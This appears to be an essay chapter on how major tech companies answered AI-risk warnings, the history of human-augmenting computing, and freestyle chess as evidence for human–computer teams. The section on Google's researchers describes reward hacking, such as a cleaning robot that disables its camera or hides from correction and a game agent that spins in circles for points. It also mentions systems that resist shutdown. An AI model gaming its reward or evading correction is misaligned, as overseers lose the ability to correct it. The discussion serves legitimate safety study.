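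That September, Nadella told an audience of Microsoft's customers, "We are not pursuing AI to beat humans at games." According to the company's transcript, *Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2016), he promised "tools of AI" that would help people solve society's most pressing problems. Google's AlphaGo and IBM's Watson were both famous for beating humans at games, so the line also set Microsoft apart from its competitors. In the same speech, he listed "agents" first among the four parts of Microsoft's AI plan. He meant assistants like Cortana. In the demonstration, Cortana reminded a user of a promise she had made by email and suggested a new time for a workout she was going to miss. She still decided what to do, so this was augmentation in the ordinary sense.

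Nadella called the whole programme "democratizing AI". Vanian (2016) pointed out in Fortune that Microsoft would benefit if more companies built software on its AI, and that the phrase meant making it easier for people to use Microsoft's products.

Bill Gates no longer ran Microsoft, but people still listened to him as its founder. A week before he sided with Musk in a Reddit answer, he told the journalist Steven Levy that he was nearer to Musk's camp than to "the Google camp". *Bill Gates*, a discussion on GreaterWrong, reproduces the interview. His reason was the loss-of-control argument, and he described an AI that "controls resources" and whose goals conflict with those of human systems. He did not want to stop or slow AI research. That spring he said of people who dismissed the concern, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" (Tegmark, 2015, *Gates & Musk discuss AI*).

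Gates kept voicing concern about AI while Microsoft was working out its message. In March 2016 he wrote that he shared Musk's and Hawking's view of what happens when a few people control a platform "with extreme intelligence", although he had seen no concrete proposal for regulating it (Hutt, *Bill Gates on Reddit*, 2016). On 1 June, four weeks before Nadella's essay came out, he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at a technology conference, according to Quartz's *Bill Gates says these are the two books we should all read*.

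By September 2017, when Gates and Nadella gave a joint interview, their views had moved closer. Gates now said that the control problem was not imminent and that "Elon and I disagree" about this, but that people shouldn't "blithely ignore" it. Nadella replied, "Control is a choice. We should try to keep that control" (VentureBeat (2017)). This was more modest than IBM's prediction that January that AI "will and should" remain under human control, because Nadella presented control as something people could lose if they didn't work for it. He said much the same in 2023, when he told CBS that the way to deal with runaway AI was "to make sure it never runs away" (quoted in Fortune (2023)). This is fine as a statement of the aim, but it leaves out how anyone would achieve it.

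### Google

Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, gave most of Google's public answers. He tended to make AI sound ordinary. In an article for the BBC, he described it as something like clever data analysis, which could choose music or pick out a few holidays a person would probably enjoy. Martindale observed in *Google's Eric Schmidt is optimistic that advanced AI won't kill us all* that Google had earned billions from this kind of personalisation, so Schmidt had an interest in thinking it harmless.

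On 28 March 2016, shortly after AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, Schmidt said at Columbia University that fears of computers running amok belonged in films. An audience member asked how to avoid the all-controlling computers of *Minority Report*. According to Roberts (2016), in *Google's Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs*, his most convincing answer was that such machines are too difficult to build. AI could solve problems only after people had done the hard work of defining them, and programming AlphaGo had taken teams of people two years. Schmidt did admit to one worry about power, that dictators and authoritarian regimes might get hold of AI.

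His point about defining problems was correct for 2016, but it is not entirely reassuring, because the loss-of-control argument begins with people defining a problem badly.

Schmidt's longest reply appeared in Fortune on the same day as Nadella's essay. He wrote it with Sebastian Thrun, who had worked with him on Google's self-driving cars and now chaired the online education company Udacity. *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidt and Thrun, 2016) began by comparing human drivers, who learn mostly from their own mistakes, with self-driving cars, which can all learn from an error made by one car in the fleet. Schmidt and Thrun then said that new technologies often meet "fear-mongering" before they improve people's lives. Critics had expected the Kodak camera to destroy art, and people had once thought electricity too dangerous. They argued that those fears faded once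 millions of people had the technology and its makers developed it openly.

Schmidt and Thrun did not dismiss the danger, though the essay's title and Kodak comparison make it easy to mock. They called doomsday scenarios "worth thoughtful consideration" and wrote, "The right course is not to panic—it's to get to work." They said that Google and other companies were doing rigorous research on AI safety, including how to make sure that people can interrupt an AI system whenever they need to and how to protect such systems against cyberattacks. The first of these bears directly on the loss-of-control argument. Their answer to the warnings was that the problem was real enough to study and that the right people were already studying it.

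Their historical comparison is weaker than the rest. They chose two technologies that turned out well, which tells readers little about how often early fears prove right. Electricity was dangerous, and it became safe enough for homes because engineers and regulators worked for decades on insulation, fuses and wiring rules. A supporter of the open letter could use the same example to argue for safety work. Also, neither cameras nor electricity have goals to pursue against their owners' wishes.

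The essay concludes that "hypothetical, long-term concerns" are "far outweighed by our excitement for the endless possibilities". This compares the concerns with a feeling, without estimating either the benefits or the risk. Such an estimate would matter because even a small chance of losing everything could outweigh a very large benefit. It would also have to consider whether society could reduce the risk and still have most of the benefits, as the open letter had proposed.

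### Facebook

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, first tried to change Musk's mind in private. On 19 November 2014, less than a month after Musk's "demon" remark, he invited Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto with four colleagues, including Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Metz (2018) reconstructed the evening in the New York Times article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*. The Facebook group argued that Musk was wrong. According to LeCun, Musk answered, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

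Zuckerberg made the argument publicly in early 2016, in an interview with Mathias Döpfner, the head of the German publisher Axel Springer. Fox Business' *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks Elon Musk is Wrong on AI* reports that he called Musk's warnings "hysterical". He told Döpfner that the machines people build serve humans by default, and "unless we really mess something up I think it should stay that way". According to Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg*, he also argued that chess computers played well because people had designed them to, and that machines would overtake humans only if people programmed them to do so.

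Zuckerberg's claim depended on people not messing something up. Bostrom's argument is about what happens when they do, and Zuckerberg gave no reason to think that they wouldn't, or that they could repair the mistake afterwards. His chess example was also out of date. In January 2016 DeepMind had unveiled AlphaGo, which had learned much of its skill.

LeCun knew far more about the technology than Zuckerberg. His best-known argument, repeated for years, is that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so machines will lack it unless people build it in. This is a good reply to films about resentful robots but a much weaker one to Bostrom, whose argument doesn't depend on any such urge.

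LeCun was also sceptical about how fast AI would advance. Metz writes that two weeks before DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo, LeCun said a machine able to beat a professional at Go was unlikely to exist yet. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none a few months earlier. Many other experts were equally surprised, and Go is a long way from general intelligence, but the mistake suggests that outsiders should be cautious when even an excellent researcher says an achievement is far off.

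The quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg became famous in July 2017. Musk had just told American governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and asked for regulation. During a live broadcast on 23 July, a viewer asked Zuckerberg about Musk's fears. Zuckerberg said that he didn't understand "naysayers" who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and that he thought it "pretty irresponsible". He said he expected AI to greatly improve people's lives within five to ten years (Axios, 2017).

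Zuckerberg then gave his reasons, which the World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI* quotes at more length. He argued that self-driving cars would save lives and that AI was already helping doctors diagnose illness and choose drugs. "If you're arguing against AI then you're arguing against safer cars", he said. He granted that people need to be careful about what they build and how others will use it. Lui (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up 'Doomsday Scenarios'*, treats this as his only caution.

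Two days later Musk replied on Twitter: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." That evening Zuckerberg published a post about AI's promise for health care and driving, and mentioned that a Facebook paper had just won an award at a leading computer vision conference.

Neither man answered the other's argument. Zuckerberg was right that delay does harm, and that people who would die in avoidable car crashes should be counted. But Musk was not against safer cars, and his own company was trying to build them. *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (Vanian, 2017) repeats an example Musk had recently used, in which an investment fund tells its AI to maximise the value of its portfolio, and the AI sells consumer shares, buys defence shares and starts a war. The story is far-fetched, but it has the same form as the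 example of the car that drives to the airport at 125 miles an hour, a problem that Microsoft's head of research had thought worth solving. Zuckerberg did not discuss Musk's example, and Musk responded to a claim about saving lives with a remark about Zuckerberg's competence.

Zuckerberg sounded less certain the following April, when he testified before Congress about Facebook's handling of data and misinformation. He said that many of Facebook's AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand".

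### Five kinds of reply

The three companies used different combinations of five replies. A dash in the table means that the company's statements described above don't include that reply.

| Reply | Microsoft | Google | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is remote | Horvitz calls the risks "very small and far in the future". | Schmidt says that such machines are too difficult to build. | LeCun doubts that progress will be fast. |
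| People will stay in control | Horvitz expects developers to be careful. Nadella calls control a choice. | Schmidt and Thrun point to research on interrupting AI. | Zuckerberg says that machines serve humans by default. |
| The benefits outweigh the danger | Nadella gives examples of benefits but doesn't weigh them. | Schmidt and Thrun say so outright. | Zuckerberg cites safer cars and better diagnosis. |
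| People feared past technologies too | – | Schmidt and Thrun cite the Kodak camera and electricity. | – |
| The critics are not computer scientists | Dietterich and Horvitz say that most are not. | – | – |

The people giving the warnings largely agreed that the danger was remote. Dietterich and Horvitz, who argued most carefully that it was remote, thought research should start anyway.

The replies about control varied the most. Zuckerberg relied on an assumption about how things normally go, and Horvitz, in January 2015, predicted good behaviour. Schmidt and Thrun gave a better reply than either because they named a piece of research that other people could examine.

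Nadella talked about AI's benefits in a way that was typical of Microsoft. eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Downplays Elon Musk's Worries About AI* (2017) reports that in September 2017 he called Musk's concern a "worthy discussion" and then turned to an app that describes the surroundings to blind people and software that helps dyslexic children read. These are excellent uses of AI and good examples of augmentation, but they have no bearing on whether a much more capable system would be safe.

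Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that the prominent critics came "mostly" from outside computer science, which was a fair description of the famous names. Oren Etzioni went further in 2018, saying that Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the worry was "very much a fringe argument". A critic's profession doesn't settle whether the argument is sound, and some critics did have technical backgrounds. Stuart Russell had co-written the field's standard textbook, and Gates had spent his career in software. At a Future of Life Institute conference in January 2017, a moderator asked nine panellists whether superintelligence was possible. Metz reports that all of them said yes except Musk, who said no as a joke. The institute had chosen the guests, so the panel was hardly a fair sample of the field, but LeCun, Etzioni and Demis Hassabis, the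 head of DeepMind, were among those at the conference.

### What Google's own researchers were doing

Google's public replies did not mention that DeepMind, which Google had owned since 2014, aimed to build general intelligence. Metz writes that DeepMind's leaders believed the kind of self-learning behind AlphaGo offered a path to superintelligence. Schmidt and Thrun mentioned AlphaGo twice, once as a success and once because Lee Sedol had become a better player by facing it, but they called it "Google's AI program" and did not name DeepMind. They also wrote that today's AI "only thrives in narrow, repetitive tasks", which was true, but DeepMind was trying to change that.

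The omission made the reassurance sound stronger than it was, because Google would help determine how distant the goal remained, though a company can honestly think a goal is distant and still pay people to pursue it. Hassabis took neither side in the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg. He told Metz that both men's views were extreme, and that researchers should use the quiet years "to prepare for when things get serious". Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* later set out a superintelligence programme for Microsoft, whose chief executive had spoken of tools.

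Google's researchers were also doing serious work on safety. In June 2016, the month of Schmidt and Thrun's essay, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out a research programme for preventing accidents in machine learning. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, another of the company's AI laboratories, and the others at OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford. By an accident they meant "unintended and harmful behavior" that comes from a badly designed system. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

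- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera, or covers the mess with something it can't see through.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone. Asking people about every object would take too long, so it has to learn the right behaviour from occasional answers.
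- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try out new ways of mopping, but it must not find out by experiment what happens when it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** The robot learned its job in an office, and its habits may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The first two problems come from giving the system the wrong objective. The problem of scalable oversight arises when the right objective is impractical to check often. The last two arise while the system is learning or when it meets conditions it hasn't learned about.

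An example with made-up numbers shows why side effects are hard to prevent. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for delivering a box and loses one for each second it takes. Going round the vase takes four seconds and going through it takes three, so the robot scores 6 for the careful route and 7 for the destructive one. The designer could take away 5 points for a broken vase, but the office also contains sockets, walls and laptops, and nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone.

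Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty. The simplest deducts points in proportion to d(s, s₀), the distance between the room's current state, s, and its starting state, s₀. But this would give the robot a reason to prevent all change, including changes that people make, so it might put back every chair that someone moves. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This version fails when suddenly doing nothing is dangerous, such as when the robot is carrying something heavy. Amodei and colleagues offered several such ideas, which they described as preliminary.

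Reward hacking soon occurred in practice. OpenAI trained a system to score points in a boat-racing video game, and according to Metz, it did so by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats.

The word "accident" made AI safety easier for engineers to study and for companies to support. Amodei and colleagues wrote that public debate had concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as superintelligent agents with badly specified goals, and that these could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Engineers already knew how to think about accidents. They could run experiments on a cleaning robot without first deciding whether they agreed with Bostrom, and a company could support the work without saying that its products might threaten human survival.

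The older worry remained under the new wording. A robot that misunderstands its goal is an example of the second step in the loss-of-control argument. In one example of reward hacking in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the robot hides from people "so they can't tell it about new types of messes", a modest way of escaping correction. The paper briefly cited work on systems that resist shutdown and presented its research as useful for both short-term and long-term risks. It described the risk of larger accidents as "more difficult to gauge" but still worth preparing for. Some of the same people were also involved. The paper thanked Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Holden Karnofsky, and one of its authors, Paul Christiano, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute's research programme, which Musk's donation had helped to fund.

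The paper differs most from the companies' public message in how it treats tools. Google's chairman was telling the public about AI-powered tools while researchers at Google were preparing for agents. Amodei and colleagues agreed that a system which only gives recommendations to people has "relatively limited potential to cause harm". But they described a trend towards systems that act directly on the world, for instance by controlling industrial machinery, and that could do harm which people "cannot necessarily correct or oversee".

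Researchers still use the five problems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains them with the same cleaning robot, which now hides its mess by knocking a towel onto itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the problems with real cases but argues that such frameworks miss important parts of what goes wrong once people use a system.

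## Where did the idea of machines that augment people come from?

The idea of machines that augment people was about sixty years old when IBM and Microsoft promoted it in 2015–2017. It came mainly from a British psychiatrist, an American psychologist and an American engineer, who published their main texts on it between 1956 and 1962. All three thought that computers could make people much better at solving problems. But the psychiatrist also hoped to build something with far more than human capacity, and the psychologist thought machines might well eventually do most of the thinking.

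### Ashby's amplifier

Ashby (1956) ended *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on control and communication in machines and living things, with a page on "amplifying intelligence". He first asked how power can be amplified when nobody can turn a little energy into a lot. A crane driver can lift a locomotive by moving a small handle because the driver's effort only moves switches, which release energy from coal or oil to do the lifting. Ashby compared the basic amplifier to a boy who moves heavy loads by getting his father to lift them. A crane designer would say that the crane amplifies nothing, but Ashby thought this was compatible with the view of a man with ships to load, for whom the amplification is real.

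He then applied this to problem solving, which he argued is largely, and perhaps entirely, a matter of picking the right option from a set. He called this "appropriate selection" and measured it in bits, where one bit is a choice between two options. Finding one card in a pack of 52 takes log₂ 52, or about 5.7 bits. Someone who makes a 2-bit choice and then a 3-bit choice still needs another 0.7 bits, whatever method they use. But the missing selection can come from another source, as the crane's energy does.

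A thermostat can amplify its owner's power of selection. If a water bath needs correcting 100 times a day, and its owner must decide each time whether to warm it or cool it, the owner makes 36,500 one-bit choices a year. An owner who can build a thermostat with 1,000 bits' worth of correct choices gets 36,500 bits of selection from it in a year, an amplification of about 36. Ashby concluded that if "intellectual power" is the power of appropriate selection, then people can amplify it too.

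In another of his examples, twenty men cannot keep 2,000 rooms at a steady temperature by hand, but they can look after air-conditioners that do. Each air-conditioner responds to the temperature of its own room, so the men never need to know it. The gain comes from leaving these decisions to the machines, and the men control the rooms only by maintaining the machines.

Ashby expected amplification to go beyond the human level. He argued that one regulator, his word for anything that keeps a system on course, can build another with greater capacity than its own. People might therefore build one "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society. Such a regulator would be closer to Bostrom's superintelligence than to IBM's Watson.

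### Licklider's symbiosis

Licklider, a psychologist who later directed government funding for computing research, based his case in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) partly on a study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957, he tried to record what he did during his working hours. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went to tasks that put him in a position to think, such as searching for information, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. Once he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise the same way, so converting the figures took him several hours, after which he saw the answer in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he often chose what to work on according to how much clerical effort it would take.

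One man timing himself is a tiny sample, as Licklider admitted. He hoped that he wasn't typical but feared that he was.

He proposed that people would set the goals, ask the questions, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle rare events that the program could not. The computer would test models against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching in a secondary role.

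All this required a much quicker exchange than the computers of 1960 allowed. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with one. The commander formulates the problem one day, spends the next with a programmer, and receives a 20-foot sheet of numbers the following week, when the battle is already over.

J. C. R. Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. In his example, a fig tree cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it, and the insect cannot eat without the tree. He distinguished this mutual dependence from "mechanically extended man", where the machine extends a person's arm or eye. Symbiosis also differed from systems that engineers had meant to automate completely, where people do whatever proved too hard to automate and are there "more to help than to be helped".

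Licklider doubted that symbiosis would be permanent. He thought it "entirely possible" that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and he was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". He made the concession to avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", a phrase that includes him. He already had some evidence of machines' abilities in a program on an IBM 704 computer, which was proving geometry theorems about as fast as high-school students in Brooklyn and making similar mistakes.

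An Air Force study group had estimated that machines could not do much militarily significant thinking alone until 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop human-computer symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most exciting in intellectual history. He qualified even his claim that people would set the goals, adding "at least in the early years".

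Licklider's figure of 85 percent is one reason to think such a partnership might be temporary. If a computer did all the preparation instantly, the person would finish the same work in 15 percent of the time. After that, a faster computer would not help, because only the person's part would be left. To speed up further, the machine would have to do some of the judging. Licklider didn't make this calculation, and it ignores any better ideas people might have once they are free of clerical work. Still, it raises the question of what the person adds once the machine judges well. Centaur chess, in which a human and a program play as one team, later tested this.

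### Engelbart's system

The word "augment" owes most of its place in computing to *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report that Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute wrote for the US Air Force. By augmenting the intellect he meant increasing a person's ability to understand a complex problem and solve it. He doubted that a lack of intelligence was what held people back. He thought they could do far more with the intelligence they had, because civilisation had already extended their natural abilities in four ways and could extend them further:

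- **Artefacts** are physical objects, from pencils to computers.
- **Language** includes the concepts people use to divide up the world and the symbols they attach to those concepts.
- **Methodology** is the set of procedures and strategies with which people organise their work.
- **Training** makes people skilled enough to use the other three.

Engelbart called the whole system H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artefacts and methodology in which they are trained. A change to one part helped only as far as the rest of the system could use it.

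He explained this with an imaginary writing machine, an electric typewriter with a pen-like reader attached. The writer sweeps the reader across a line of an old draft, and the machine types that line in the new one. At first this only saves typing. But a writer who can move text easily can also put down thoughts in any order and sort them out afterwards. Because notes are now easy to update, he can keep special files that feed into whatever he is working on. Those files let him attempt more complicated work. If he keeps his old habits, he only types somewhat faster. The machine's main function later became common as copy and paste.

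His other well-known example is an architect who designs a building on a three-foot screen with a computer "clerk". The architect enters floors and walls, and the clerk shows the building from any angle. It calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. It also combines the daily movements of the building's future users to show where they will get in each other's way. The architect still makes the design decisions. When the design is finished, a builder or client can load it with the thinking behind it and add notes, so the machine also changes how these people work together.

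Engelbart knew Ashby's idea. During the study, people joked that he was looking for an "intelligence amplifier". He rejected the term at first because he was not trying to make anyone more intelligent, but later accepted it on the understanding that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system, not to the person alone.

Engelbart also planned to speed up the research by starting with tools for computer programmers, who would use their improved abilities to build the next tools. Three years later, I. J. Good described a similar loop, the "intelligence explosion", in which machines rather than people design the better machines.

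Engelbart expected that if change were left to the market, new equipment would arrive slowly and people would change their habits a little at a time. He wanted researchers to redesign the equipment and the habits together. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), a shorter version of his report, describes the framework as tentative but still calls for changes in "working environment, thinking, skills, and methods of work". In a passage that HyperHall reproduces, he also wrote that tomorrow's institutions "can be (must be)" far better adapted to their environment, and that this would require them to make much better use of people's intellectual power. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* says that technology was not the main focus of his research.

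Engelbart became famous for his technology, though. In December 1968 he showed an audience in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, links between documents and a shared screen on which he worked with a colleague many miles away. An annotated copy of *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing* describes this as a 90-minute live demonstration, now known as "the Mother of All Demos". The mouse reached ordinary buyers in the 1980s with the Macintosh and Windows. Long before IBM talked about augmentation, the computer industry had therefore been adopting Engelbart's artefacts and leaving out most of the rest of his system.

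### The rival programme

John McCarthy, the mathematician who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the mid-1950s, wanted machines to do on their own the things that people call intelligent, rather than to augment people. He and Marvin Minsky, who shared this aim, founded an AI group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958.

John Markoff, a technology reporter at the New York Times, wrote the best-known history of the two programmes. In *The Future of Work*, he describes two laboratories on opposite sides of the Stanford campus. In one, McCarthy set out in 1964 to simulate human abilities, which he thought would take about ten years. In the other, Engelbart was trying to extend them. Markoff calls the first approach AI and the second IA, for "intelligence amplification" or augmentation. He argues that they produced two communities, AI researchers and human–computer interaction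 designers, which still work largely in isolation from each other.

Markoff, in *Second Thoughts on Autonomy*, quotes McCarthy's recollection that he invented the name "artificial intelligence" partly "to escape association with" cybernetics, Ashby's field, and to avoid dealing with its founder, Norbert Wiener. IBM likewise chose "augmented intelligence" to get away from the associations of McCarthy's term.

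Markoff's history was easy to find when the companies were working out their messages. Carnegie Council's *Global Ethics Corner* (2011) quoted him on the "basic tension" between AI and IA the year Watson won *Jeopardy!*. His book on the subject, *Machines of Loving Grace*, came out in August 2015, two months before IBM's big campaign for cognitive computing.

The original texts don't divide neatly into the two camps. Licklider, a hero of augmentation, called himself an AI enthusiast. Engelbart wrote that in a real sense people had been developing "artificial intelligence" for centuries by improving their means of thinking. The camps disagreed about what to build and for whom, but someone could want to augment people without believing that machines would always be less capable than people. Markoff himself points out the paradox that the same machines that extend people's abilities can also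 displace them.

By 2016 many AI researchers shared Engelbart's aim of augmenting people. In Robohub's *Turning the lens on robotics reporting* (2016), Markoff guessed that half the field felt strongly about keeping people in the loop. He named Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as one of several well-known researchers who considered Engelbart a hero. So Microsoft's talk of augmentation reflected a sincere belief, at least in its research laboratory.

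### What the companies kept and what they dropped

At Davos in January 2017, IBM's Ginni Rometty used Licklider's word when she said that for most companies it would not be "man or machine" but "a symbiotic relationship". According to WRAL TechWire, she also said that IBM's purpose was to "be in service of what humans do". Licklider would have distinguished service from symbiosis, because a machine that only serves is his "mechanically extended man", while in a symbiosis each side depends on the other.

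Her reason for needing such machines was closer to the original ones. *AI Will be A Partnership of Man And Machine* (Singh, 2017) reports that she said the word "cognitive" referred to "cognitive overload", because people would soon have more information than they could absorb. The engineer Vannevar Bush had made the same complaint in 1945. Engelbart quotes his description of an investigator "staggered by the findings and conclusions of thousands of other workers".

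IBM's researchers had read Licklider, and they built a system that allowed the rapid exchange between people and computer that his battle commander lacked. *Symbiotic Cognitive Computing* (Farrell, Lenchner and colleagues, 2016) describes a meeting room at IBM's main laboratory with a wall of sixteen monitors, microphones, cameras and a software agent called Celia. In the test case, a team is looking for a company to buy. The members ask aloud for firms of a certain kind and size, Celia displays them, and the team debates the results. Celia also advises on which firms best match the team's preferences. The meeting ends with a short list of firms for people to investigate in more depth.

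Celia also takes over part of the job that Licklider gave to people. He had them state the criteria, whereas Celia infers the criteria from what the team does. Farrell and colleagues call the system's building blocks "cogs", a term they took from a book by Minsky, so the room combines ideas from both of Markoff's camps. IBM's executives did something similar on a larger scale when they used the language of augmentation to sell the products of AI research.

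Veres (2017) argued in *Strong Cognitive Symbiosis* that the hype around companies like IBM and Microsoft suggested they had overcome problems in AI, but that simple examples from language showed cognitive computing still struggled with them. He proposed taking Licklider's symbiosis as the model instead.

Licklider conceded that machines might one day dominate thinking, but later writing about augmentation left out this time limit. Farrell and colleagues praise him as "remarkably prescient" but leave the concession out of their summary of his paper. John Kelly of IBM, in his article for CRA, lists "self-directed goals, common sense, and ethical values" as "uniquely human qualities", without a qualifier like Licklider's "at least in the early years". IBM's principles of January 2017 include no time limit either.

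IBM did not present the partnership between people and computers as temporary. An executive in 2016 could reasonably think it had a long time left, since the Air Force group's date of 1980 had turned out to be much too early and Licklider had allowed for as long as 500 years. But the people warning about superintelligence were asking what would happen after the partnership ended. Licklider's paper does not answer that question, though it acknowledges that the partnership will probably end.

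IBM also left out Engelbart's demand that people and institutions change along with the machine. Kelly told CRA readers that "humans and our institutions learn to adapt and evolve", and that there was no reason to expect anything different this time. Engelbart thought this adaptation was most of the work and that somebody had to plan it. IBM did keep the training, promising to help people learn to use its systems, and at Davos Rometty wanted schools to match their teaching to what businesses need, according to WRAL TechWire. Such training prepares workers for the machine but leaves their organisations largely unchanged.

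In IBM's cancer project in Houston, Watson did not work with the hospital's new record system. Engelbart would have treated the records, the doctors' routines and the program as one system from the start.

Toyota came closer to his approach. Markoff told Robohub that the carmaker had once pushed towards fully automated assembly lines but had begun to put people back into them. An automated line may be extremely reliable, but it stays as designed, while skilled workers who know the process can suggest improvements.

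## Does a person working with a machine outperform the machine alone?

The augmentation message rested on a factual claim that people and machines do better together. This can mean that a person does better with the machine than without it, which customers usually notice, or that the pair does better than the machine alone, which is a reason to keep the person. Between 2010 and 2017, the favourite evidence for the second, stronger claim came from chess.

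### Kasparov's experiment

In May 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Kasparov then wondered what would happen if people and computers played as partners. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes the first "Advanced Chess" match, which he played against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998. Each player had a PC running chess software. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because Topalov's computer caught the tactical mistakes that Kasparov would have punished. In a 2017 TED talk (transcript on Amara), Kasparov admitted that neither of them had combined human and machine skills well.

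No computer played alone in León, so the match could not show whether a pair was better than a machine. The website Playchess.com made that comparison possible in 2005 by holding a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two versions of the chess supercomputer Hydra failed to reach the last eight. When four players were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that the strongest player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer, but two amateurs won the tournament four days later.

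Steven Cramton, a school soccer coach, and Zackary Stephen, a database administrator, both from New Hampshire, won a freestyle chess tournament. Some of the grandmasters in it had ratings about 1,000 points above theirs. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), the pair used three ordinary computers and won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against a Russian grandmaster, who also had a strong human partner.

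The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from experience or because their programs agreed on them. Each man investigated different lines, and they compared the programs' evaluations of the promising ones. They knew which kinds of position each program evaluated badly, and they tried to look further ahead than the programs calculated. They had also prepared their openings thoroughly. They won the only decisive game of the final using an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of online games.

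Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a "better process" was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably in his view, to a strong player with a machine and a worse process. That is a lot to conclude from one tournament whose final was decided by a single game. The fairest test of what Cramton and Stephen added would have been to let their three computers play without them, but Kasparov reports no such test.

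The computer scientist Kenneth Regan later assembled better evidence. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used a newer program, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves in 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments of 2005–2008 and about as many by computers alone in the same years. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the move Stockfish rated best, but they did slightly worse than the computers on two measures of how serious their errors were. This supports an advantage for teams in those years, though a less clear one than Kasparov's word "overwhelming" suggests.

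Results in later tournaments were also mixed. In June 2007 a 32-processor computer playing on its own came first in the qualifying stage (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). But it finished sixth in the final, which a married couple won with computer help (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

### How the story spread

Economists took up the story after Kasparov's essay. Tyler Cowen discussed freestyle chess at length in *Average Is Over*, and Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee made a similar claim for human–computer teams. IT Jungle's *As I See It* (2014) retells Brynjolfsson's version, in which the amateurs won by "better teamwork". By 2016 the idea had reached the Pentagon, where Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, spoke of "centaur warfighting", borrowing the chess term for a team of humans and computers.

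Technology companies used the story of the 2005 chess tournament to promote augmentation. In October 2016, Mark Palmer of the software company Tibco cited it in AIwire as evidence that augmented intelligence was superior to artificial intelligence. He wrote that "even average players" beat the most powerful computers once they had a program to help them. Quartz suggested that the tournament might be more instructive about AI's future than Deep Blue's victory or Watson's. IBM's *20 Years After Deep Blue, a New Era in Human-Machine Collaboration* quotes Kasparov on AI's power to extend human capabilities and adds, "This view mirrors IBM's."

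Axios (2017) also brought the story into the argument about AI's dangers, contrasting Kasparov's optimism with the fears of pessimists like Stephen Hawking. It reported Kasparov's view that people and computers working together would "always" be the most powerful combination, a claim that went far beyond what a tournament held twelve years earlier could show. Palmer's phrase "average players" also left out most of what Kasparov had found interesting, since Cramton and Stephen knew their programs unusually well.

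### How the human contribution shrank

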